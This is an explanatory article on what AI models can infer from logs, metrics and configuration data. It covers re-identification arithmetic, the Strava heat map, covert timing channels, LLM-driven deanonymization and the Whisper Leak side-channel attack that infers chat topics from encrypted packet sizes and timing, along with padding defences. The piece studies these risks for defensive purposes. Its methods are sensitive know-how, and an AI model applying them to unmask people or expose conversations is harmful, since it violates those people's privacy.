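# What capable AI models can infer from logs, metrics and configuration data

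## What is operational telemetry, and why is it treated as harmless?

Operational telemetry is the data that a computer system records about its own operation, such as which requests arrived, how long each took, how busy the processors were and which settings were in force. Engineers collect it to find faults, plan capacity and notice attacks. Much of it is metadata, which describes an activity through details such as its time, size or address but leaves out its content. Organisations usually guard it less closely than the messages, medical notes or payment details that the same systems handle. Whether this is justified depends on what a reader could infer from it, and that reader may now be an AI model that can go through millions of lines, write its own analysis programs and search the web for context.

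### Logs, metrics, traces and configuration data

An invented example illustrates all four kinds. A clinic runs an online booking service where patients sign in, choose a department and pick an appointment. The service keeps a request log, hourly measurements of processor load and a configuration file.

A log is a record of events, usually with one line for each. When a patient opens the page of free appointments, the clinic's server writes:

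`2026-11-03T09:14:22Z user=48213 GET /dept/7/slots size=18432 delay=212ms`

The line gives the time, a pseudonymous user number, the path of the page, the size of the response in bytes and the delay before the server sent it. The number 48213 replaces the patient's name, and a separate database holds the table that links the two. Other programs write less structured text. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a line with four parts: a timestamp, a severity level such as INFO, the name of the function that produced the line, and an unstructured message.

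A metric is "a measurement captured at runtime", in the words of OpenTelemetry's *Signals*, a documentation page from an open-source project that makes tools for collecting telemetry. The clinic stores one such number per machine per hour:

`2026-11-03T09:00Z host=web-02 cpu_busy=61%`

A trace follows a single request through all the programs that handle it. It consists of spans, each covering one unit of work, and according to documentation on Mintlify the spans form a tree, so that the span for loading a page can contain another for searching the calendar. The clinic has not switched tracing on. If it did, a line might look like this:

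`trace=9f3c span=find_slots parent=load_page service=calendar duration=148ms`

Configuration data are the settings that tell a program how to run. Two lines from the clinic's file:

`db_host = records-db-02.north.clinic.example`
`fertility_intake_form = off`

The first contains a hostname, the name of a machine on a network. The second is a feature switch, which lets developers install code for a new function but keep it hidden until they are ready to offer it.

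### From the machine to the reader

Programs send their telemetry to a collector, which is software that gathers it from many machines. According to Dash0, which sells monitoring tools, a collector has receivers that take the data in, processors that modify it, and exporters that send it on to storage. The processors are the natural place for a privacy filter. Honeycomb, another vendor, documents how processors can mask card numbers or email addresses before the data leaves the customer's environment.

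Organizations often use outside companies to store and analyze their telemetry, so those companies may hold a copy. Who is responsible for handling sensitive data then depends on contracts and habit. Splunk divides that responsibility between itself and its customers. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* assigns it to whoever installs the tools, because the software cannot determine what is sensitive in a particular setting.

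The reader, at the far end, is whoever or whatever analyses the telemetry, and the term covers their skill, tools, budget and outside knowledge. Readers include on-call engineers, the security team, contractors and the vendor's support staff. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search, can also be a reader. If asked why bookings failed overnight, an agent can search the request log, compare it with the processor metric, open the configuration file and look up any name it does not recognise. Readers have all this access because telemetry is of little use if people have to apply for permission while the service is down.

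Some companies publish their telemetry. Aghili and colleagues list cluster records that Google has published in three versions, a 2019 Microsoft dataset with 1.9 billion readings from 2.6 million virtual machines, and a series that Alibaba updated as recently as April 2025. Researchers use them to study scheduling and failures. The same paper reports that privacy worries discourage organisations from sharing production logs. Organisations are therefore far more cautious about logs than about figures on how hard their machines are working.

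### The low label and the two arguments for it

Suppose the clinic's data policy has three levels. Appointment details and medical notes are "restricted", staff rotas are "internal", and the telemetry is "low: operational data, no patient information". Because the telemetry is labelled "low", every developer may read the request log, the monitoring vendor receives a full copy, and a support engineer may paste fifty lines of it into a ticket without asking anyone.

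One argument for calling telemetry harmless is that it contains no content and no names. On this view, harming someone requires knowing who they are and what they said or suffered from, and a request log shows neither. Any sensitive data in the log is assumed to be there by mistake. OpenTelemetry's security advice reflects this view when it refers to protecting telemetry that "shouldn't but might" contain sensitive information. The remedy is then to filter out stray names and card numbers.

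The argument is sound for many lines. Taken alone, a record that a processor was 61% busy at nine o'clock reveals nothing private. The argument's weakness is that it judges each field separately. A quasi-identifier is a field that names nobody by itself but can single a person out when combined with others. The time of a visit can be a quasi-identifier for anyone who knows when a colleague was on the booking site. The path also contains a 7, and any patient who opens the site can see which department that number refers to.

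The other argument is that, even if someone could piece together a fact about patients from the clinic's log, the labour would usually cost more than the fact is worth. The work would take a skilled analyst, some outside knowledge and perhaps several days. The volume of logs strengthens this argument. Aghili and colleagues cite large systems that produce 120 to 200 million log lines an hour. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need almost four years to read 120 million lines. Software has long been able to search and count at that scale, so the scarce resource is judgement about what to search for and what a pattern means.

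That judgement is an inference, meaning a conclusion about something not recorded in the data. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained AI model to answer requests, which is more clearly called model serving. Both can happen at once, as when a company runs an AI model on the clinic's log and the model infers that user 48213 is probably pregnant.

The arguments fail in different ways. Whether the log contains names doesn't depend on who reads it. The labour argument relies on skilled analysis being expensive, so it would weaken if analysis became cheaper, even if the log stayed the same.

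### Which parts of a log do professionals consider sensitive?

In *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, Aghili, Li and Khomh (2025) provide the best evidence on how people who work with logs view privacy in them. They sampled 2,000 lines from each of 25 public log datasets and used a parsing tool to separate the fixed wording of each line from the parts that vary, which gave them 18 common attributes. They then read five privacy laws and standards, none of which deals specifically with software logs, and reviewed 58 research papers. Finally, they surveyed professionals. Of the 61 who replied, 45 had experience with logs and could take part.

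IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, ranked first both in the research papers and among the respondents, 86% of whom considered them sensitive. They appeared in 80% of the datasets, second only to timestamps, which appeared in all of them. The papers and the professionals often differ on other attributes.

| Attribute | Datasets containing it | Papers treating it as sensitive | Respondents calling it sensitive |
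|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 80% | 59% | 86% |
| Hostname | 44% | 5% | 59% |
| File path | 72% | 7% | 52% |
| IDs (process, device and similar) | 72% | 17% | 43% |
| Web address (URL) | 24% | one paper | 39% |
| Configuration details | 36% | 9% | 18% |
| Date and time | 100% | 28% | 18% |
| Response time | 8% | not listed | 4% |
| Response size | 36% | 10% | 2% |

The right-hand column indicates how these professionals would view the clinic's request log, which has no IP address. A sizeable minority would be troubled by the user number and the page path, fewer than one in five by the time, and almost nobody by the size and delay. In the configuration file, most would object to the hostname and few to the feature switch.

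Aghili and colleagues treat configuration as more sensitive than their respondents do. They count it among nine generally sensitive attributes because details of a company's computing environment could help an attacker. Their list does not include times, response sizes or delays, and they even advise researchers to rely less on altering timestamps and focus on other attributes, because tasks such as detecting anomalies need accurate times.

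These figures are a small group's opinions about attributes, and nobody in the study tried to infer anything from the logs. The datasets are public, several are decades old, and they may not resemble what a company keeps today. But 40% of the respondents worked in data privacy, which should have made the answers more cautious, so the 2% for response size is more notable. Some respondents objected to using a fixed list. One wanted to know who would receive the data and what outside context they had, and another thought sensitivity could depend on whether the website was about healthcare or gaming.

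People do not always anonymise the log attributes they consider sensitive. In the survey, respondents with experience of anonymising logs explained why. Just over half mentioned the loss of usefulness, 38% said they anonymise only what policies or regulations require, and 14% said their logs are not shared outside the organisation.

### The Strava heat map

The best-known case of harmless-looking aggregate data revealing something unintended comes from Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides by GPS. In November 2017 it released a world map that lit up the places where its users had exercised. The map drew on more than 3 trillion GPS points from a service with 27 million subscribers, according to The Japan Times (2018). The points came from customers' devices rather than Strava's own machines, but the reasoning behind the release was the same as for the clinic's label. The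 Future of Privacy Forum's *If You Can't Take the Heat Map* notes that the company had taken steps to remove identities and merge individual tracks.

Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that US bases stood out on the map. Fortune (2018) explains that so many people wear trackers in North America and Europe that little stands out there, whereas in a war zone the wearers are mostly soldiers and aid workers. Merging the tracks hid each runner among the others, but the others were also soldiers, so the merged tracks still showed where the bases were. The discovery took little work, since Ruser was looking at a free map.

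Sources disagree about how much the map revealed. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) cautioned that the "secret" sites people were posting were far more often open secrets that local reports had already revealed. It added that the map was sometimes inadequate for useful analysis without auxiliary data, meaning outside information to combine with it. According to Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, the map revealed a previously unknown American base in Niger and the layouts of some installations, which troops had traced by running around the perimeter. The map could therefore reveal the internal paths of a base even if its existence was common knowledge.

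The US military responded in 2018 by banning geolocation features on official and private devices in areas designated as operational, as Garamone reported in *New DOD policy prohibits GPS-enabled devices in deployed settings*. Strava's map now shows heat only where at least five different athletes have been active, according to the5krunner's *Strava Heatmaps vs Competition* (2026). That rule protects a lone runner but does little for a garrison, where five people could easily run in the same place.

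The problem continued after both measures. According to Slayton, Sky News found in August 2026 that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in the US Central Command region, many of which Iran later attacked. At one air base in Jordan, the posted runs stopped in March and resumed in April, concentrated around the barracks. In July, a strike on the base's housing killed three soldiers. Individuals had made these workouts public, which is a cruder leak than the merged map, and the report contains no proof that Iran used them. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, comes closer to showing a link, writing that US military officials had received reports that forces in war zones were targeted with commercially available location data.

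Officials still defend the view that this data is harmless. When the app exposed staff at British bases in 2026, the Ministry of Defence told LBC, a British broadcaster, that it did not consider fitness apps an operational threat and that the locations of bases were public anyway. The second point does not address LBC's concern, which was that the data would let anyone identify who works at which base, and perhaps follow a classified deployment.

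The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Chinese firms, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, that combine AI with open data and sell information they claim can "expose" the movements of US forces. This claim is a sales pitch and does not establish how accurate the product is. It is still relevant to the labour argument, because it suggests that these firms expect the work to be profitable.

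### Side channels and covert channels

The soldiers revealed the perimeter unintentionally by going running. Security engineers call such an unintended trace of an activity a side channel. The clinic's response sizes are another example. A department with forty free appointments produces a longer page than a department with two, so someone who sees only the sizes can learn something about which page a patient opened.

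A covert channel is a path that nobody designed for messages but that a sender deliberately uses to pass them. For example, a dishonest programmer could alter the clinic's server to wait an extra millisecond when needed to make the recorded delay odd for a 1 or even for a 0. Each request then carries one binary digit, and 27 requests are enough to send any eight-digit number to an accomplice who is allowed to read the log.

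The same column of delays could serve as a side channel or a covert channel, but the defences differ. To defend against a side channel, the clinic has to weaken the connection between the activity and the record, for instance by padding every response to the same length. A covert channel requires it to find the sender or change the values enough to garble the message. A scan for names and card numbers would catch neither, because the log contains only ordinary-looking numbers.

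## Why does what data reveals depend on who reads it?

The clinic's policy rates each field of its request log separately, but a reader can combine the fields, follow one user number through hundreds of visits and add facts from other sources. How much the reader learns this way depends on both the log and the reader. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction, helps separate the two.

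### How harmless fields combine

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely possibilities takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. Identifying one person among eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000) = 32.9 bits, so 33 yes-or-no answers are enough if each halves the number of people remaining. A fact that is true of a share p of the population supplies −log₂(p) bits towards that total. A primer by EFF, a digital-rights group, puts a birthday without the year at 8.51 bits, because one person in 365 shares it. It puts a star sign at 3.58 bits and living in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents at 23.81 bits.

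How much a field reveals depends on what the reader already knows. Bits from independent facts add up, so knowing a person's sex adds one bit to what their birthday reveals, while facts that overlap add less. A star sign adds nothing if the reader has the birthday, and Capricorn adds only 1.63 bits if the reader knows the person was born in December. The same arithmetic applies to technical fields. A browser sends its name and version to every website in the User-Agent string. By EFF's measurements, this string carries about 10.5 bits on average, which means that about one browser in 1,500 shares it.

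If the clinic has 50,000 patients, a reader of its log needs only 15.6 bits to identify one of them, far fewer than to pick one person out of eight billion. Suppose a colleague saw a patient open the booking site at 09:14, when twenty patients were using it. The time supplies 11.3 bits. If the colleague also glimpsed the department, and one in ten of those twenty patients opened its page, the path supplies another 3.3 bits, leaving two candidates. Yet few of the professionals in the log survey considered times sensitive.

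Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth was probably unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. A rough count of bits leads to a similar expectation. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds the three fields up to 29.7 bits, while identifying one person in the US population takes 28 to 29. Because the margin is so small and people are not spread evenly over postcodes and ages, some people will still share a combination. The 87% may be too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and arrived at 63%.

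A reader can put a name to a unique record only by finding the same combination of fields in a list that includes names. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Anyone could match it against hospital records that contained the last three fields. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a later test on volunteers who had shared their DNA data anonymously with the Personal Genome Project. Of the 579 who had given all three fields, Sweeney's team named 241, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records, and the project confirmed nearly all of the names. The 42% is well below either estimate of uniqueness, presumably because many volunteers were missing from the lists.

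Places and times single people out even more readily than demographics. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information, so each point has to add about five, by ruling out all but one in 35 of the people who still match. An hour at a particular antenna easily does that, unless two points give much the same information, as two consecutive hours at home would. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell only roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that formula, the data would have to be about a thousand times coarser to halve uniqueness.

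Critics argued that such figures come from small datasets. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that only 1% of people would be unique in a set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, checked this against three months of records from a million people. Four points still singled out 98% of them, and a statistical model extrapolated this to 93% for a country of 60 million. Their lower bound for that country was only 22% with four points and 87% with five. But El Emam's method was inaccurate when they checked it against known data. Using 200,000 people and two points, it predicted that 30% of the full million would be unique, when the true figure was about 70%.

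People's habits also affect how easily they can be singled out. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out about 75% of people and that further points never raised the share much above 80%. The clinic's log records times to the second, more finely than any of these datasets, but patients book appointments far less often than phones connect to antennas.

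### How weak signals add up

A reader can also gain from seeing the same weak clue many times. Suppose the clinic's pages are slightly larger, on average, for patients in long-term treatment, because they list more past appointments. One response size reveals almost nothing about a patient. The usual measure of such a signal is the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a signal with an AUC of 0.55 is barely better than chance.

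If the sizes follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the AUC depends only on d, the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *The Relation Between Bayesian Fisher Information and Shannon Information* (2019) gives an equivalent formula for an ideal observer. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of 0.18. When the reader averages n independent readings, the gap between the groups stays the same but the random spread shrinks by a factor of √n, so d grows by √n:

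AUC after n readings = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC of one reading))

For an AUC of 0.55, Φ⁻¹(AUC) is 0.126. Averaging a hundred readings multiplies that by ten, which raises the AUC to Φ(1.26), or 0.90. With four hundred readings, it rises to Φ(2.51), or 0.994. The reader only needs to collect enough readings, average them, and have a field that ties them to one person, as the clinic's user number does.

Real readings are rarely independent. Twenty visits to the same page on one afternoon are close to a single reading copied twenty times. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1+(n−1)ρ times what it would be under independence, and n readings are worth only n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many readings the reader collects. For a signal that starts at 0.55, the AUC develops as follows:

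| Readings | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.994 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Longer records of power draw can reveal more, but the gain is smaller than the number of readings suggests. In *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) simulated three data centres on a model of the New England grid. They tested how well a detector could tell, from power draw alone, whether the centres' AI training jobs were rising and falling in step. Its AUC rose from 0.71 with 3.2 seconds of readings to 0.84 with a minute. At 20 readings a second, a minute contains 1,200 per site, but the load stays correlated for about five seconds, so only about a dozen are effectively independent.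 Even allowing for this, the AUC improved more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. With the constant that Chaudhary and colleagues fitted, the rule gives about 0.60 for the shortest window, well under the measured 0.71, and 0.86 for the longest, slightly over 0.84.

### What the data holds and what a reader can use

Two people with the same log can still learn different amounts from it. The theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948 leaves this difference out, because it assumes a reader of unlimited ability. Its central quantity for the present purpose is mutual information. For telemetry X and a fact Y about a patient, it is

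I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the fact before anyone reads the log and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. If half the patients have a condition, H(Y) is one bit. A log that settles the question for every patient has one bit of mutual information with the condition, and an irrelevant log has none.

The data-processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for every function t, means that no calculation on the telemetry X can increase its mutual information with Y. Sorting a log, averaging it or running an AI model on it can preserve or lose information about the patient, but cannot add any. This limit applies to a reader who has only the telemetry. A reader who also has auxiliary data Z is limited by I(X,Z;Y), which can be much higher.

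Most readers stay far below the ceiling. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. A text encrypted with a known public key has the same mutual information with any fact as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing time could work out one from the other. To an ordinary reader the encrypted version is worthless. They therefore defined a quantity that takes the reader into account, predictive V-information, also known as usable information. V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f takes the data x, or nothing at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for Y. Two definitions follow:

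H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The term −log₂ f[x](y) is a penalty that grows as the probability a method gave the true answer falls. It is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for one eighth. Usable information is the amount by which the data lowers the reader's best average penalty. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

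The dishonest programmer's message, hidden in odd and even delays, is a small example. If its ones and zeros are equally common, the column of delays has one bit of mutual information with the message per request, whoever reads it. A reader who can only tell whether a delay is long or short guesses each digit no better than a coin toss. That reader has one bit of uncertainty per digit with or without the log, and so gets essentially no usable information from it. The accomplice, who checks whether each delay is odd or even, has no uncertainty left and gets one bit of usable information per digit.

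Xu and colleagues say their measure violates the data-processing inequality, because decrypting a text increases the usable information in it. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this better, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but it does not apply to usable information, which can increase when data is decrypted or rearranged.

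Usable information never falls as ability grows, provided every reader already knows the base rate, meaning how common the fact is among all cases. Xu and colleagues prove that adding methods to V can never raise the best penalty, with or without the data. Usable information is the difference between these two penalties, so it could still shrink if the new methods improved blind guesses more than informed ones. But blind guesses have no room to improve when every reader knows the base rate. Under the same condition, usable information never exceeds mutual information. It is an average over many cases, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure for a single case can be negative, meaning the model would have predicted better without the data. This could happen when a man books his wife's maternity appointment through his own account.

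Sound cryptography limits what even very capable readers can learn from data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide data into the structure that a reader with a fixed amount of computation can learn and a remainder that looks random to that reader. They prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string, has almost no learnable structure for any reader with a realistic amount of computation, although the key determines every digit. A better model therefore learns no more from properly encrypted content, but it can still examine the content's size and timing.

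Finzi and colleagues also give configuration files full of random keys, file paths and arbitrary switches as an example of data with negligible structure. They measure the general patterns that a model could learn from data and reuse. A model would learn no such pattern from the clinic's switch for a fertility form, but it may well infer from the switch what the clinic is planning.

### What a capable model may add

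A capable model may make existing methods cheaper, bring outside knowledge to the data, or suggest a pattern that nobody had looked for. The evidence is strongest for lower cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of proposed matches were right, their system of language models found 45.1% of the true matches, while an adaptation of an older statistical method found 0.1%. But a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, so Lermen and colleagues attribute the threat more to lower cost than to superhuman ability.

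*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) makes the same argument about location data. Movement traces were always unique, but the labour of linking a trace to a name protected people. In the study, AI agents worked on 43 traces, simulated around volunteers' real home and work addresses, and correctly named 18 people. On average, each trace took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, which works out to about $5.35 per correct name. At such prices, the clinic can no longer assume that uncovering a fact costs more than the fact is worth.

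Outside knowledge helps a reader infer more from a log. A model may have learned in training how hospitals name their servers or what a certain error code means. This adds methods to V, so the model can use more of what the log already holds. An agent can also look up facts about a particular person. The agents used by Thees and colleagues did this with a Swiss buildings register, public directories and social media. Such facts are auxiliary data and raise the ceiling itself, so nobody can tell from a log alone how much it could reveal.

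There is much less evidence for new hypotheses about where to look, but the power experiment indicates how much they could matter. When Chaudhary and colleagues gave a neural network the raw power curves, it was 74.5% accurate on data from the same simulated run but 34% accurate on a new run, which is chance with three options. It had memorised the shapes of the curves. A small network given only the correlations between sites kept working on new runs, though on an easier task with two options. The raw curves also contained those correlations, so the improvement came from knowing to calculate them.

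People chose the feature in that experiment. A model that proposed features for thousands of log columns could find patterns that cheaper labour alone would miss. It would also find more coincidences. At a 1% false-positive rate, testing 1,000 irrelevant columns produces about ten false discoveries.

### Why rare facts stay hard to find

False discoveries are a particular problem when the thing sought is rare. Suppose a detector catches 98% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and one user in 10,000 is a real case. Among a million users there are 100 real cases, of which the detector finds 98. It also flags 1% of the remaining 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,097 alarms, only about one in a hundred is right:

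P(real case, given an alarm) = (0.98 × 0.0001) / (0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0097

Raising a chance of one in 10,000 to an even chance takes 13.3 bits of evidence. An alarm is 98 times as likely for a real case as for any other user, so it provides 6.6 bits, about half of what the reader needs. If one user in 100 were a real case, the same alarm would be right about half the time.

This is an excellent detector by the usual measure. If its scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, its AUC is about 0.999, higher than that from averaging 400 independent readings. Yet even with a high AUC, most alarms can still be false. Similarly, Lermen and colleagues point out that when matching accounts, most guesses will be wrong if few of the people sought have a match. Most of their own experiments assume that everyone has one.

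Some readers can tolerate this many errors. A company selling a drug for a rare disease would reach patients 97 times as often by following these alarms as by advertising at random. But an insurer that refused cover after every alarm would be wrong 99 times in 100, and would harm the people it wrongly refused.

Cheap labour can ease this limit because the reader can afford to check every alarm again. If a second test were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would keep 96 of the 98 real cases and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about half of the remaining alarms would be right. But a second test on the same log will tend to repeat the first test's mistakes. To get the full benefit, the reader needs evidence from another source, such as a public register or a social media page.

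## What do the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal?

Suppose the clinic adds an AI assistant to its booking site so that patients can describe their symptoms and ask which department they need. Because the connection is encrypted, a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network cannot read the messages, but can see the size and timing of each data packet. The size and delay columns in the clinic's request log hold similar information, and fewer than one in twenty of the surveyed professionals considered those columns sensitive.

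### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

Websites and AI services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. The two sides first agree on a secret key. The sender uses the key to generate a long string of random-looking bytes and combines each byte of the message with one byte of that string. Nobody can read the result without the key, but it is as long as the original plus a fixed overhead:

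size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Some older ciphers round the size up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which hides the exact size. Encryption does not change the timing, because each packet leaves as soon as the program sends it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) stress that exposing size and timing is not a weakness in the cryptography. TLS protects content and was never meant to hide how much of it there is.

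An AI service exposes more than most services because it usually sends each answer as a long series of small packets. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user does not have to wait. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that each packet from the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had 102 bytes of fixed data in addition to the token. A packet of 107 bytes followed by one of 109 must then contain tokens of five and seven characters, as when DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability".

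The pauses between packets also reveal information. Many services save time with speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Predictable passages pass the check and arrive in bursts, while harder ones arrive more slowly. According to an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, an observer could use these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75%, compared with 2% for random guessing. For one of the four decoding schemes tested, it fell to 24% when the model's answers were more random.

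In the first well-known attack of this kind, Weiss and colleagues (2024) worked out the length of every token and had a language model write sentences to fit. This reconstructed the response in many cases, according to Microsoft's announcement of the Whisper Leak research. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding. Many services now also put several tokens in one packet, which defeats the original method because the observer can no longer see the length of each token.

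### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, asked only whether an observer could tell what a conversation was about, without reconstructing any of it. They assumed an observer who only monitors traffic, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone in the same café.

The researchers' target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to enquiries about international law, and sent each version 100 times to every AI service. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random to stop services from reusing stored answers. All answers were streamed, with the models set to vary their wording. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the target question and tested them on the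 other 20.

The experiment used three classifiers. LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The LSTM is a small neural network that processes sequences. DistilBERT is a small language model that predates modern chatbots. McDonald and Bar Or adapted it by sorting packet sizes and pauses into 50 bins each and treating every bin as a word.

The precision of such a detector is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and its recall is the share of on-topic conversations that it flags. A detector that flags only the clearest cases has high precision and low recall. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about the same as the share of on-topic conversations in the test, which was close to 50% here.

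With the best classifier, scores were 98% or more for 13 of the 28 models tested and above 97% for 17. They ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100.0%, after rounding, for Mistral Large. Size was usually a stronger clue than timing. The LSTM scored 100.0% on Mistral Large from sizes alone but 64.3% from timing alone. Timing was slightly more useful for Google's Gemini models, which put many tokens into each packet.

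### One conversation in 10,000

An internet provider would see far more unrelated conversations than this test contained, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the precision for one target among 10,000 other conversations. For 17 of the 28 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, and for eight of those also at 50% recall. If 100 of a million conversations were about money laundering, a detector with 100% precision and 20% recall would flag 20 of them and no others.

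These figures are projected from a much smaller test, and a single false alarm would have changed them drastically. Four of the models have exactly the same precision at 50% recall, 10.5%. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce that number, since it scales up to 4.3 false alarms per 10,000, against an average of half a target found. So "100%" probably means that no false alarm occurred among about 2,340 test conversations, a fifth of the background set. That result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 13 in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right even at 50% recall, because targets are so rare.

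McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading these estimates conservatively, and Microsoft cautions in its announcement that the volume and diversity of the test data limit them. The choice of background questions also matters. Random Quora questions will include few on topics close to the target, such as tax evasion, which a detector would most easily confuse with it.

An observer can do better with more data. In an extended test on GPT-4o with 121,111 recorded conversations, scores kept rising as the training data grew. Someone who watches the same user for months can also combine many weak signals. The experiment tested only single questions, so it does not show how much more an observer could learn from longer conversations.

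### Padding, grouping and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to protect the traffic. The table shows their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Measure | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | What an observer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing, and roughly how much text the answer contains |
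| Five tokens to a packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | The size of each group and the pauses between groups |
| Decoy packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | The real packets, mixed with the decoys |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models, where five or more tokens per packet removed most of the risk. But the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's two Qwen models, which already averaged 4.4 tokens per packet. Decoys do not slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic. They lowered the score based on packet sizes from 87.8% to 70.8% for one DeepSeek model but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

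Microsoft considers the padded service no longer at practical risk, despite the score of 92.9%. The figures for rare topics partly support this. Every model that scored below 94% had a precision of 4% or less at 10% recall, so at least 24 in 25 alarms would be false. This offers little reassurance if the topic is common, or if the observer only wants a shortlist of people to watch more closely.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral did so by adding random text of varying length to each streamed message. Some providers declined to act and others never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending tokens in groups, probably for efficiency. All the scores were measured before the fixes.

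A provider's fix does not automatically protect the businesses that build on its models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google host themselves. If the clinic's assistant uses a model from a vendor that groups tokens, the clinic's own web software may split the groups and send the patient one token at a time. In the researchers' tests, a small LSTM sorted medical conversations into ten topics with 73.0% accuracy using traffic from a direct connection to GPT-4o, and with 92.0% accuracy using traffic from a chatbot built on the same vendor's models with a popular web framework.

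### Identifying the model or the agent

The pattern of packets can also reveal which AI system produced an answer. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten small open models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, identified the correct model 97.7% of the time. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was still 92%. Adding instructions around the prompt cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

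The classifier may have recognised the serving setup more than the model itself. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that burst sizes provide 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten equally likely models apart. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. The size of the smallest burst barely varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that fixed records added by the serving software could explain this. If so, the same model run by another company on different software would have a different fingerprint.

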